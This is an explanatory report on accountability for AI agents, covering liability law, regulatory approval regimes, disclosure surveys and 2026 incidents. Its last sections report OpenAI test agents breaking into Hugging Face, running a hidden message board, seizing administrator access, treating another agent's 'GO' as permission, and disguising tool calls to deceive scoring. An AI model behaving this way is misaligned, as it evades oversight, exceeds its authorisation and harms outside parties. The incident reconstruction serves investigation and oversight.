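The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. The manufacturer must pay for certain kinds of harm caused by a defective product even if it wasn't careless, and it can't exclude that liability through a contract with the injured person. The manufacturer also stays liable for defects caused by updates under its control, which matters for a product whose model changes on day 12.

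The directive also addresses the problem that the manufacturer usually has all the evidence. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to copy prescriptions, and a patient is harmed after getting ten times the right dose. Once she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if she shows an obvious malfunction in normal use, or a breach of mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm. According to the directive's recitals, failing to equip a product with legally required logging functions counts as such a breach.

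If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the patient may only have to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions, and a good log is probably its best evidence for doing so.

The directive doesn't help the electrician, because it covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not a purely financial loss such as a refused loan. It also doesn't treat information as a product, so courts will have to decide when a model's wrong answer is a software defect and when it is merely false information.

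### Moffatt v. Air Canada and later cases

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could book a flight at full price and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

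Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" because Air Canada was treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It held the airline responsible for what the chatbot told customers, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The airline pointed out that another page gave the right policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known to believe that page over the chatbot.

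The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the sum was small, but it fits an older rule that South and colleagues describe. Under the law of agency, which covers people who act for others, an employee who reasonably appears to have authority can bind the company, even if his boss had secretly told him not to act. Lawyers still disagree about how this applies to software, which isn't a legal person. But the electrician would have a good argument that a letter from the lender's own address is the lender's letter, whatever private rule the officer had given the agent.

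Other courts have held companies responsible for their software's output. In the same month, a regional court in Kiel, Germany, ruled against a business-information website whose software had automatically published a false report about a company's finances. In 2025, however, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a suit by a radio host about whom ChatGPT had invented an embezzlement accusation, partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors and the journalist who got the answer hadn't believed it. Such warnings might help OpenAI in similar cases, but a lender can hardly warn customers that its loan refusals may be baseless.

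Suppliers can also be sued. Workday sells software that screens job applications for employers. In July 2024, a federal court in California let a discrimination claim against Workday go ahead, on the argument that employers had delegated part of the hiring decision to it. In May 2025, a court in Florida let product liability claims over the design of Character Technologies' chatbot go ahead, and the parties later settled. Neither ruling decided that the company was at fault, but both make it harder for a supplier to argue that only its customer can be sued.

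A defendant also can't rely on having followed common practice. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case in which a court found a tugboat owner at fault for not having a working radio, although few tugs had one. A radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A lender whose agent sends refusals without a check for approval might face the same argument.

### What suppliers' contracts leave to the customer

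The lender could try to recover its losses from the company that supplies the model, but the standard contract makes that difficult. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms both made the customer responsible for evaluating outputs, with human review where appropriate. With some exceptions, they also limited each side's total liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months and excluded liability for lost profits.

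Suppose the lender pays €40,000 a year for its model, and a flaw in a new version leads to bad loans that cost it €2 million. Even if the lender could prove that the supplier was at fault, it would probably recover no more than €40,000, or 2% of the loss. Both companies agreed to defend business customers against claims that the model's output infringed copyright, but they offered no such protection if the model misread a tax return.

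There is a case for this arrangement because the supplier doesn't know whether its model is used to write birthday cards or to decide on loans, and the lender can add a gate that checks for approval. But the lender can't inspect how the model works or prevent it from getting worse at reading tables. Large customers can negotiate better terms, while a small lender usually has to accept the standard ones. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must at least agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to meet its duties.

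### Many hands and the nearest human

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computing makes it easy for responsibility to disappear. One of the main reasons is what she called "the problem of many hands", a term from political theory. So many people contribute to a system that nobody seems to be the one who caused the harm. One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal. Programmers, managers and hospital staff all played a part. With the loan agent, the contributors also include companies that have never dealt with each other directly, such as the model's provider and the supplier of the credit data.

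Better records partly answer this objection, because some contributions are hard to identify only because nobody logged them. But if the search engineer, the model provider and the harness author all did reasonable work that failed in combination, even a perfect log won't show that anyone was at fault. The law can still decide in advance who pays. Nissenbaum recommended strict liability for software producers, which doesn't depend on fault, and the new directive works in much the same way.

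According to Kierans and colleagues, nuclear operators stay liable for harm that third parties cause if the plant's security was inadequate, and American law caps the total liability for an accident. The researchers argue that AI companies should likewise answer for misuse of their systems. That goes rather far for ordinary office agents, because a model provider can't secure a lender's database the way an operator secures a reactor.

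Rules about who pays for harm don't settle who gets blamed for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned that blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator absorbs blame and protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot switched off and the crew had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with.

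The aftermath of a 2018 crash in Arizona also fits her description. An Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, while prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber. Investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for poor oversight of its drivers and for doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine does the work.

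Both objections can be true of the same case. Several firms could share responsibility for the loan agent's design without any of them answering for it, while the credit officer gets a formal warning because her name is on the file. The UK's test of reasonable steps offers a way to avoid this, because it depends on what someone in that position could have done. The officer could have checked a letter she saw, but she couldn't have repaired the memory search. A senior manager could have ordered tests of the search before the lender used it.

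### When a human approval counts

A company can make almost any automated decision look like a human one by having a person approve it. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had signed off on payment refusals that a computer had prepared in batches. Over two months, they refused more than 300,000 requests and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account and said that the process sped up payments for routine tests. If the figures are right, a doctor's signature on one of those refusals is weak evidence that the doctor considered the patient's case.

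European law can treat an automated output as a decision even when a person or another company makes the formal decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that banks decided about loans. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a score counts as an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR restricts such decisions when they have significant effects on people. European data protection authorities say that a review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result.

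For the credit officer, an approval should carry personal responsibility only if the lender can answer yes to these questions:

- Did she see the documents behind the decision, and not just the agent's summary?
- Did she have the time and training to check them?
- Could she say no without having to justify every delay to her boss?
- Did the letter really wait for her answer?

On day 21, the agent sent the refusal letter without asking her, so she isn't to blame for it. The manager who let the agent send refusals without human approval has to explain that choice. If she had approved the letter from a screen that showed only an income of €31,000, most of the responsibility would lie with whoever designed the screen. If she had had both tax returns open and approved the refusal anyway, the lender could fairly hold her to account for the mistake, but the lender itself would still have to answer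 to the electrician.

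## How regulated industries admit AI systems

The lender can largely decide for itself when an officer has to approve a letter. Makers of drugs, medical devices and aircraft have less freedom, because regulators also check the tools and methods behind their products. Rules for admitting AI exist or are being prepared in all three industries and in banking, but only some are final, and even fewer are binding.

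### Annex 22 for EU drug factories

The EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice already have an annex on computerised systems. *Annex 22*, a July 2025 draft from PIC/S, an association of drug inspectorates from inside and outside the EU, would add one on AI. The draft covers critical uses, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these, a factory should use only models that have stopped learning and always give the same output for the same input. This rules out large language models, the type behind the loan agent, for critical uses. They may do non-critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for the output.

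The draft requires a factory to review the evidence for a model and keep it available, even if a supplier trained and tested the model. It doesn't require the factory to submit the model for approval in advance. Before testing starts, an expert in the manufacturing process takes responsibility for a description of the model's task and of every kind of input it may receive, including rare ones. The expert also sets the pass mark, which must be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces.

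Suppose a factory's staff catch 92% of cracked vials, and a camera system catches 47 out of 50 (94%) in a test. With so few vials, the camera's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 98%, so the factory hasn't yet shown that the camera is as good as its staff. The factory also needs to have measured how many cracked vials its staff catch. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) points out that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the people they want to replace.

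The test data must stay separate from the training data, and the factory records how many times it has used the test data. The count is useful because a team that tries 20 versions on the same vials and keeps the best one is partly selecting for luck. During the test, the system should record which features led to each decision. If the model's confidence is very low, the factory should consider having it output "undecided".

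Once the model is in use, the factory controls changes to the model, the software around it and the process it serves. It must document each change, decide whether to test again, and fully justify any decision not to. It also monitors the model's performance and checks that the inputs still match the original description.

Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* gives an example of why the inputs need monitoring. Its author, a consultant, had a client whose AI tool rated the risk of procedural deviations, and quality staff approved each rating. A review of several months of results found that one site never got a "high" rating. The model had learned from a sterile products factory, but this site did packaging. When the model didn't find words such as "sterile", it gave a low or medium rating. Each rating had looked plausible on its own.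 The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

The draft doesn't create a new signatory for the model's decisions, and the Qualified Person still certifies every batch.

Annex 22 was still a draft in early November 2026, so nobody can yet say whether the final text will exclude language models. The European Medicines Agency, or EMA (2026), received about 1,300 comments on it. Many opposed a categorical ban on specific technologies, according to GMP Publishing. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* describes a workshop then held in summer 2026, where the agency asked experts which safeguards might make language models acceptable. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, put publication in early 2027.

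### Change control plans for US medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to authorise many medical devices before they go on sale, and again before the maker changes them in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A maker that retrains its software every few months could therefore have to apply each time. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed the FDA to authorise planned changes together with the device, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance isn't binding, but a maker's plan becomes part of the device's authorisation.

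The maker submits three things:

- a description of the specific changes it intends to make;
- a protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way the update reaches users;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, alone and in combination.

Software that looks for broken wrists on X-rays from two brands of machine might have a plan that allows retraining on new images and adding other brands, as long as the software still finds at least 90% of fractures on a protected test set. The maker can release a retrained version that finds 93% without asking the FDA again, but has to keep the old version if the new one finds only 88%. Using the software on children would go beyond the plan and need a new submission, and lowering the pass mark to 85% generally would too.

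The software does not change between updates unless the plan provides for automatic changes. The maker monitors how the software performs in hospitals and approves each update through its own quality system, so no FDA official approves the 93% version.

*MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products under AI Act* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that European guidance on medical devices also deals with predetermined changes. Under the AI Act, if a high-risk system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

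A plan of this kind works only if the maker can describe the change beforehand. A company that rents a general-purpose model can't do that for its provider's next version. It could at most specify the test that any new version would have to pass.

### IDx-DR and its limits

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. It was the first authorised device to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. In a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites, it correctly classified 87.4% of the patients who should have seen a specialist because their disease was more than mild, and 89.5% of the rest.

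The company had to accept narrow limits in return. The software couldn't learn from the patients it screened. It worked with one model of camera and tested for one disease, so a patient with glaucoma could get a negative result. It wasn't authorised for pregnant women, people who had already had laser treatment or surgery on the retina, or people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss. If the image quality was sufficient, the software could only recommend seeing an eye specialist or coming back for another test in 12 months.

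These limits made the system testable because the company could list every permitted input and output. Its founder, Michael Abràmoff, has said that the maker of an autonomous system should accept liability for its errors. Under the standard contracts for general-purpose models, the maker disclaims most of this liability. IDx-DR isn't a language model or an agent, so its success is weak evidence about whether the loan agent could pass a similar process.

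### Model-risk guidance for US banks

From 2011, American bank supervisors relied on guidance called SR 11-7 for banks' statistical models, such as those that estimate who will repay a loan. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it in April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

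The guidance is final but not binding. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bank won't face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. Supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or violations of law (KPMG, 2026).

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the OCC calls "novel and rapidly evolving". The consultancy Management Solutions says that other AI models remain covered and that banks are expected to use their general risk management for generative and agentic AI. If an American bank handled the electrician's application, the guidance would apply to a statistical model that calculated her credit score but not to the agent that read her tax returns and wrote to her.

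Under this guidance, a bank checks the covered models itself instead of submitting them for approval. It assesses whether the method makes sense for the model's purpose and later compares the predictions with what happened. If a model predicted that 3% of a group of borrowers would default and 5% did, the bank should find out why. The guidance also covers monitoring, internal responsibilities and products from outside suppliers. It has no prescriptive requirements, so each bank decides which version to freeze, when a change requires new validation and who signs off.

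An opinion piece in American Banker objected that the exclusion left bankers to work out agentic AI for themselves. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that examiners were nonetheless asking where banks used AI in lending and whether the banks could switch it off. By October, examiners were also asking whether banks could audit an agent's decisions, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources.

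In November, the OCC published a framework for examiners that covers generative and agentic AI. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists some controls that banks should consider, including limits on what a system may access, human approval for consequential decisions, and records that let someone reconstruct significant actions. But the framework creates no new requirements and mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Other laws fill part of the gap. For example, an American lender that refuses a consumer's application must give her the specific reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them, whatever software it used.

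### EASA's proposal for aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a proposal on AI trustworthiness in November 2025, and the consultation closed in February 2026. The proposal was the first of two steps, with rules for particular parts of aviation to follow. Most of the AI Act's requirements don't apply directly to aircraft, but the EU has to take them into account when it makes aviation rules.

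EASA groups systems by how much they do without a person. Level 1 systems assist a human, level 2 systems team up with one, and level 3 systems act largely on their own. The proposal covers the first two levels. EASA's earlier research with the company Daedalean included a neural network that finds the runway in camera images.

Under EASA's approach, the applicant defines the conditions in which the network may operate, such as daylight, certain types of runway and a range of distances. It then has to show that the training and test data cover those conditions, that the network performs well across them, and that the pilot can understand its output and take over. The network stops learning before approval. In service, the system has to detect when it is outside its permitted conditions, and it records data for later analysis.

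Under existing aviation rules, an approved design organisation can usually approve a minor design change itself, while a major one generally goes to EASA. The applicant declares that the design meets the requirements, and EASA issues the certificate. Retraining a network so that it recognises runways differently would probably count as a major change.

Approval can't rest on test results alone. European rules for large aeroplanes allow a catastrophic failure at most about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers would need around three billion test hours without such a failure to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years. Software developers therefore also follow DO-178C, which involves tracing each requirement to the code that implements it. This isn't possible with a neural network, because nobody can say which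 of its millions of parameters implement the requirement to recognise a wet runway. EASA's approach links the requirement to the training and test data instead. This is a sensible substitute, but it gives less assurance, since a network can learn something unintended even from well-chosen images.

### Why traceability is the hardest property

Drapeau lists four requirements in Annex 22 that a general-purpose model can hardly meet: independent test data, explanations, confidence scores and control over the version. Some of these are smaller obstacles than he suggests.

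He thinks the independence of test data can't be proved, because the factory can't inspect the provider's training data. But the draft allows a factory to collect its test data after training has ended. If the provider froze the model in June, a report the factory wrote in October can't have been in the training data. The October report may closely resemble older ones, but so will most of the reports the model has to handle in practice.

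A factory can also control which version it uses, by contract or by running a downloadable model on its own computers, at least until it wants a newer one. Running its own model would also make it easier to get identical outputs. The confidence score is a bigger problem, because a language model can assign a high probability to a false sentence. The factory can still measure errors on test cases and send every doubtful type of case to a person.

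Of the four properties, traceability is the most difficult for large language models because their decisions are hard to explain. For a small model that rejects vials, engineers can estimate how much each feature of the image contributed to a decision. The methods available for large language models give a much less complete account, and an explanation the model writes is only more output. A log can show which documents the model received, but not reliably how it got from them to "medium risk". The factory can appoint someone to answer for the result and compare it with the documents, but neither step explains how the model reached it.

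### Four ways to admit AI

The four industries use different combinations of the same basic methods.

| Method | Example | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep AI out of critical steps | Language models under draft Annex 22 | No critical decision depends on a system that is hard to test | The factory loses any benefit in those steps |
| Freeze the version | IDx-DR | Test results still describe the system in use | Known errors remain until a new version passes |
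| Approve a range of changes in advance | FDA change control plans | The maker can improve the product without a new application | It works only for changes that the maker can foresee |
| Keep a qualified person as decision-maker | Language models in non-critical drug work | Someone with authority answers for the result | The person may not notice the error |

The last method is the easiest to adopt and probably the easiest to get wrong. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter issued in April, concerns a small Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs. The firm had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records, and nobody had reviewed them properly. It had also sold drugs without first validating its manufacturing process. When inspectors pointed this out, the firm replied that the AI agent had never told it about the requirement.

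If the firm resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear the agent's output. The inspectors also found insects in the building and missing laboratory tests, so AI was far from the firm's only problem. The case still shows why the reviewer has to be qualified. Someone who doesn't know that the law requires validation can read a full set of procedures and not notice that validation is missing.

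For the loan agent, combining the last three methods would work best, and the agent would still do most of the reading and writing.

### The case that the rules are too rigid

Drapeau's main objection is that drug factories have always worked with variable processes. Tests that use living cells don't give identical results each time, and neither do people. Factories handle this by setting limits, training staff and monitoring results. Requiring identical outputs from a model is also a poor way to make it safe, since a model that misreads a tax return the same way every time would pass.

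He suggests that factories approve the person and the AI system together, as they already test the staff and the room together for sterile production. In a regular trial run, operators carry out all their usual tasks but fill the containers with a nutrient liquid instead of the drug. If microbes grow in the liquid, the run fails, whether the room or the people caused it. An equivalent test for AI would check whether a particular reviewer, using a particular version of the system for a particular task, can spot an invented reference or an altered fact under realistic time pressure.

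This is a good proposal, though it could be expensive. A factory with 40 reviewers, three tasks each and four model updates a year would have to run 480 assessments annually. The comparison with people also has limits. Two inspectors with different training will often make different mistakes, so one may catch what the other misses. A single model can make the same mistake at every site that uses it, as the packaging case suggests.

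Regulators have accepted part of the objection. The FDA's change control plans already let manufacturers improve a device without a new application each time. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC has asked how its examiners can tell unsafe use of new technology from properly controlled experiments, because banks may need room to test and improve the technology before full use.

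EMA has not gone as far. Its questions for the workshop included how to validate models that keep changing and how a factory can check safeguards that run on a supplier's computers. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and human oversight would be enough. If so, the final Annex 22 could allow language models in some critical work but still bar them from decisions such as whether to release a batch.

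## What product surveys and incidents show about deployed systems

A drug factory tests a system before using it in production, but most buyers of an AI agent have only what its developer chooses to publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects this information for 30 widely used agents. It appeared in February 2026 and describes the products as of 31 December 2025.

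### How the Index chose and coded 30 products

The team used language models to find 95 candidates, then screened them against three sets of criteria. A product had to work largely on its own, make at least three tool calls in pursuit of a general goal, change something outside the conversation, and handle unfamiliar tasks. It also had to be significant by at least one measure, such as 10,000 online searches or a developer worth $1 billion. It had to be available to the public and usable for general work without programming skills.

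The 30 products in the Index include 12 chat applications, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, and five agents that mainly operate a browser or computer. The other 13 are platforms on which companies build agents for their business processes. A lender would probably use one of these platforms. The Index leaves out products for a single field, so it wouldn't include an agent sold only for loan decisions.

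Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, or 1,350 in total, from documentation, websites, demos and published papers. Each researcher covered the same fields for every product, and at least one other person reviewed each entry. The researchers didn't run experiments on the agents' behavior. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

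### What developers publish

| Subject | Count among the 30 products |
|---|---|
| Activity records | 10 show detailed traces of actions along with the model's reasoning, and 6 show only summarised reasoning |
| Usage monitoring | 12 offer none, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit |
| Stopping the agent | 20 document a way to pause or stop it, and 4 run autonomously without one |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 21 have no documented default |
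| Identification to websites | 7 publish stable identifiers that a website can check, and 6 resemble an ordinary browser |
| Internal safety tests | 25 publish no results |
| Tests by outsiders | 3 document them, and 23 have no public information |

The ten products with detailed traces don't necessarily have an audit trail. A user may be able to watch each step on screen, but the count doesn't cover how long the product keeps the trace or whether anyone can edit it. For many of the business platforms, Staufer and colleagues couldn't tell from public documents whether a customer can monitor individual runs.

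Identification matters most to people outside the deployment. If the loan agent looks up the electrician's business on a public register, the register's log may show only a visitor using Chrome. ChatGPT Agent was the only product that signed its web requests, so a website could check where they came from. The website's log could then serve as a second record of what the agent did, much as the mail server's log does for letters.

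Four products had a system card (a developer's report on a system's risks and test results) for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. One of the paper's case studies gives the number as only two, so the exact count is doubtful. Most of the others have at best a report on the underlying model, which can't cover the memory search, summaries or permissions that a harness adds. Those parts failed in the electrician's case.

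The business platforms publish more about data security. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, has several security certifications and has undergone a penetration test by an outside firm, but HubSpot doesn't publish the test's method or results. By default, Breeze requires a person's approval for actions, though agents that start automatically can run without it. Whether the credit officer's rule about refusals held on such a platform would therefore depend on how the lender configured it.

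### Undisclosed and absent features

The Index uses "None found" when the researchers found no public information and "None" when they confirmed that something doesn't exist. Its best-known figure is that 135 of the 240 safety fields had no public information. Some of those safety measures may still exist. A platform might show its log format to paying customers under a confidentiality agreement, and the researchers could have missed documents in other languages because they searched only in English and Mandarin.

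Among business platforms, 66% of safety fields were empty, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. Of all 1,350 fields, 227 were empty. If the safety count and the total use the same coding, only 92 of the 1,110 non-safety fields were empty, or about 8%. Some of that difference is to be expected, since a release date is easier to find than a safety test. Still, developers who document their products this thoroughly could presumably say more about safety if they wanted to.

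The companies' silence is weak evidence that the Index is accurate. A company with good safety results had a reason to point them out, but it may have been too busy to answer an email from academics.

The lender's first step is to ask the supplier for a sample log before signing the contract, whether the logs are undisclosed or don't exist. A regulator needs to know which is true, because a duty to publish the log format may be enough if the logs exist, but if they don't, developers have to build them.

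The Index also can't show what customers add to the products. A lender could put a poorly documented product behind its own gateway and record every tool call there. To find out how common this is, researchers would have to take a random sample of organisations that use agents and ask to see a log, because asking only whether they have one would mostly measure how confident they are that they do.

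### A scan of six open-source projects

Outsiders can examine the code of open-source agents as well as the documentation. Nian and colleagues scanned six well-known projects with their own group's program, which looks for patterns associated with security weaknesses. It produced 617 findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept whatever the model sends them without checking it, such as an email tool that would send the electrician's refusal to any address.

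The researchers present this as indirect evidence about audits, arguing that a system with basic security flaws is unlikely to produce records an auditor can trust. The argument is convincing for some flaws. For example, if one agent can pose as another, the log can't reliably show which of them acted.

The connection is much weaker for the largest group of findings, because an email tool that doesn't check addresses can still record every address it uses, while a perfectly secure tool may record nothing. The number of findings therefore can't replace the group's own measures of action coverage and record fidelity. A direct test would be to run each project on tasks with known actions and count how many of those actions the log preserved.

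The findings are also warnings from an automated scanner, which placed only 134 of them in its highest confidence tier. Most of the six projects are research code. One simulates human behaviour and another tests how well agents run machine-learning experiments, so their developers had little reason to build logs for an inspector. The researchers acknowledge that the scan gives no information about commercial products.

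The group's proposed "Auditability Card" would help a buyer more. It turns the five parts of their audit verdict into questions for a supplier and adds a sixth about what happens if logs are missing. In their partial card for Aegis, their own program for checking tool calls, they acknowledge that Aegis can't recover missing logs. A lender could send the same six questions to every supplier on its shortlist.

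### The incidents of 2026 and how long they took to surface

Working out what happened in an incident from the records is a harder test than a questionnaire. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The table compares that incident with two others.

| Event | When it happened | Discovery and attribution | Disclosure |
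|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face noticed the attack by 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July | By Hugging Face on 16 July, by OpenAI on 21 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Came to light in August | Government told on 10 September |
| Breaches during Anthropic's tests | From April | By 30 July | By Anthropic on 30 July |

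The Australian government learned of the Medicare incident 84 days after it happened. At least three months passed between the first breach in Anthropic's tests and the disclosure. The Hugging Face attack surfaced much faster, largely because the victim noticed it. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to discover that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI had seen warning signs long before that. According to its technical report, an agent in a training run left a note on 12 May asking other agents for a missing file. It left the note in an internal store that agents were supposed to use only for installing software. Other agents found such notes and answered them, and the store gradually became a message board. By late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the board and had also seen cases of forbidden internet access.

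On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an evaluation whose agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. After the store broke down on 4 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for detection and response didn't know that the message board existed or why it mattered. Agents built a new message board on 8 July.

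So staff had noticed the message board at least twice before the attack, but the information didn't reach the people who decided to restart the tests. The nuclear shift-turnover procedure is meant to prevent this kind of failure.

Even after Hugging Face published its disclosure, OpenAI didn't recognise the attack as its own. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether it was affected. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials found in an internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

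OpenAI has since changed its procedures. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) commits the company to clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, the people on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The run on 27 June continued by default, but under the new rule a severe alert of that kind would stop it.

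### What the records showed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. The company used AI agents to analyse it and, within hours, reconstructed the timeline, identified the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity. Commercial models had refused to process the log because it contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face ran a downloadable model on its own computers. An organisation that plans to investigate incidents with AI should test beforehand whether its model will process logs like this one.

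Hugging Face could tell from the log what the attacker had done, but not which model was behind the attack or who was running it. OpenAI had that information. A victim's record and an operator's record are both incomplete, and without a shared identifier someone has to connect them by hand. In this case, the revoked credentials linked the two records.

OpenAI also let outsiders examine its side of the incident. Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on over 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning. The investigators established that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about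 700 had joined the attack.

They could also trace orders from one agent to another. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that came directly or indirectly from this coordinator. In an example from OpenAI, an agent noted that it had no permission to act against Hugging Face and stopped. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

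A log that recorded only approvals would have shown an approval here, even though the order came from an agent with no authority to give it and no person had directed the attack. The loan agent's approval field therefore has to show that the approver was a person with the right to decide.

### What the investigators could not establish

METR tested how complete its transcripts were by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of it because many had small gaps. This is a good practical way to estimate action coverage because the board provides a second source to check the transcripts against. The method can't count messages that agents exchanged elsewhere, though METR found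 signs of only a small number.

A more basic gap was that the transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. METR had to estimate the action times and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

The agents had also tried to falsify the evidence. They believed, wrongly, that the test's scoring software would read their transcripts to check for cheating. Over 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that an agent had deliberately disguised, so that the recorded command differed from the one it ran. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. METR saw no successful deletion of messages or transcripts but couldn't rule one out. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system hosting it.

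For this reason, the agent and its log shouldn't share a computer or a set of permissions. A signed log written by a separate gateway would have removed much of the doubt, provided the agents couldn't reach the gateway either.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents overlooked a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between two datasets in another. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but wasn't confident that it would have detected them.

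It is also uncertain why the agents broke in. Before METR's report, The Decoder, a technology news site, described the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that the break-in seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored. The investigators based this on the agents' messages and written reasoning, which are the best evidence available but may not show what caused an action.

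The agreed scope excluded other questions, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR wrote that the report was missing no important information except where noted. It accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, but no other payment. It admitted considering, while drafting, whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future.

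According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. Airlines have worked under a similar arrangement for decades, with the main difference that accident investigators don't need an invitation from the airline.

### Tests, training and customer use

The Hugging Face attack began in internal tests, and the message board first appeared during training. Anthropic's breaches also happened in tests. None of these agents was working for a customer, so the incidents can't show how often customers' agents behave this way.

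The conditions of OpenAI's tests made trouble more likely. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do. It later found that ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Many of the tasks were also probably impossible. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

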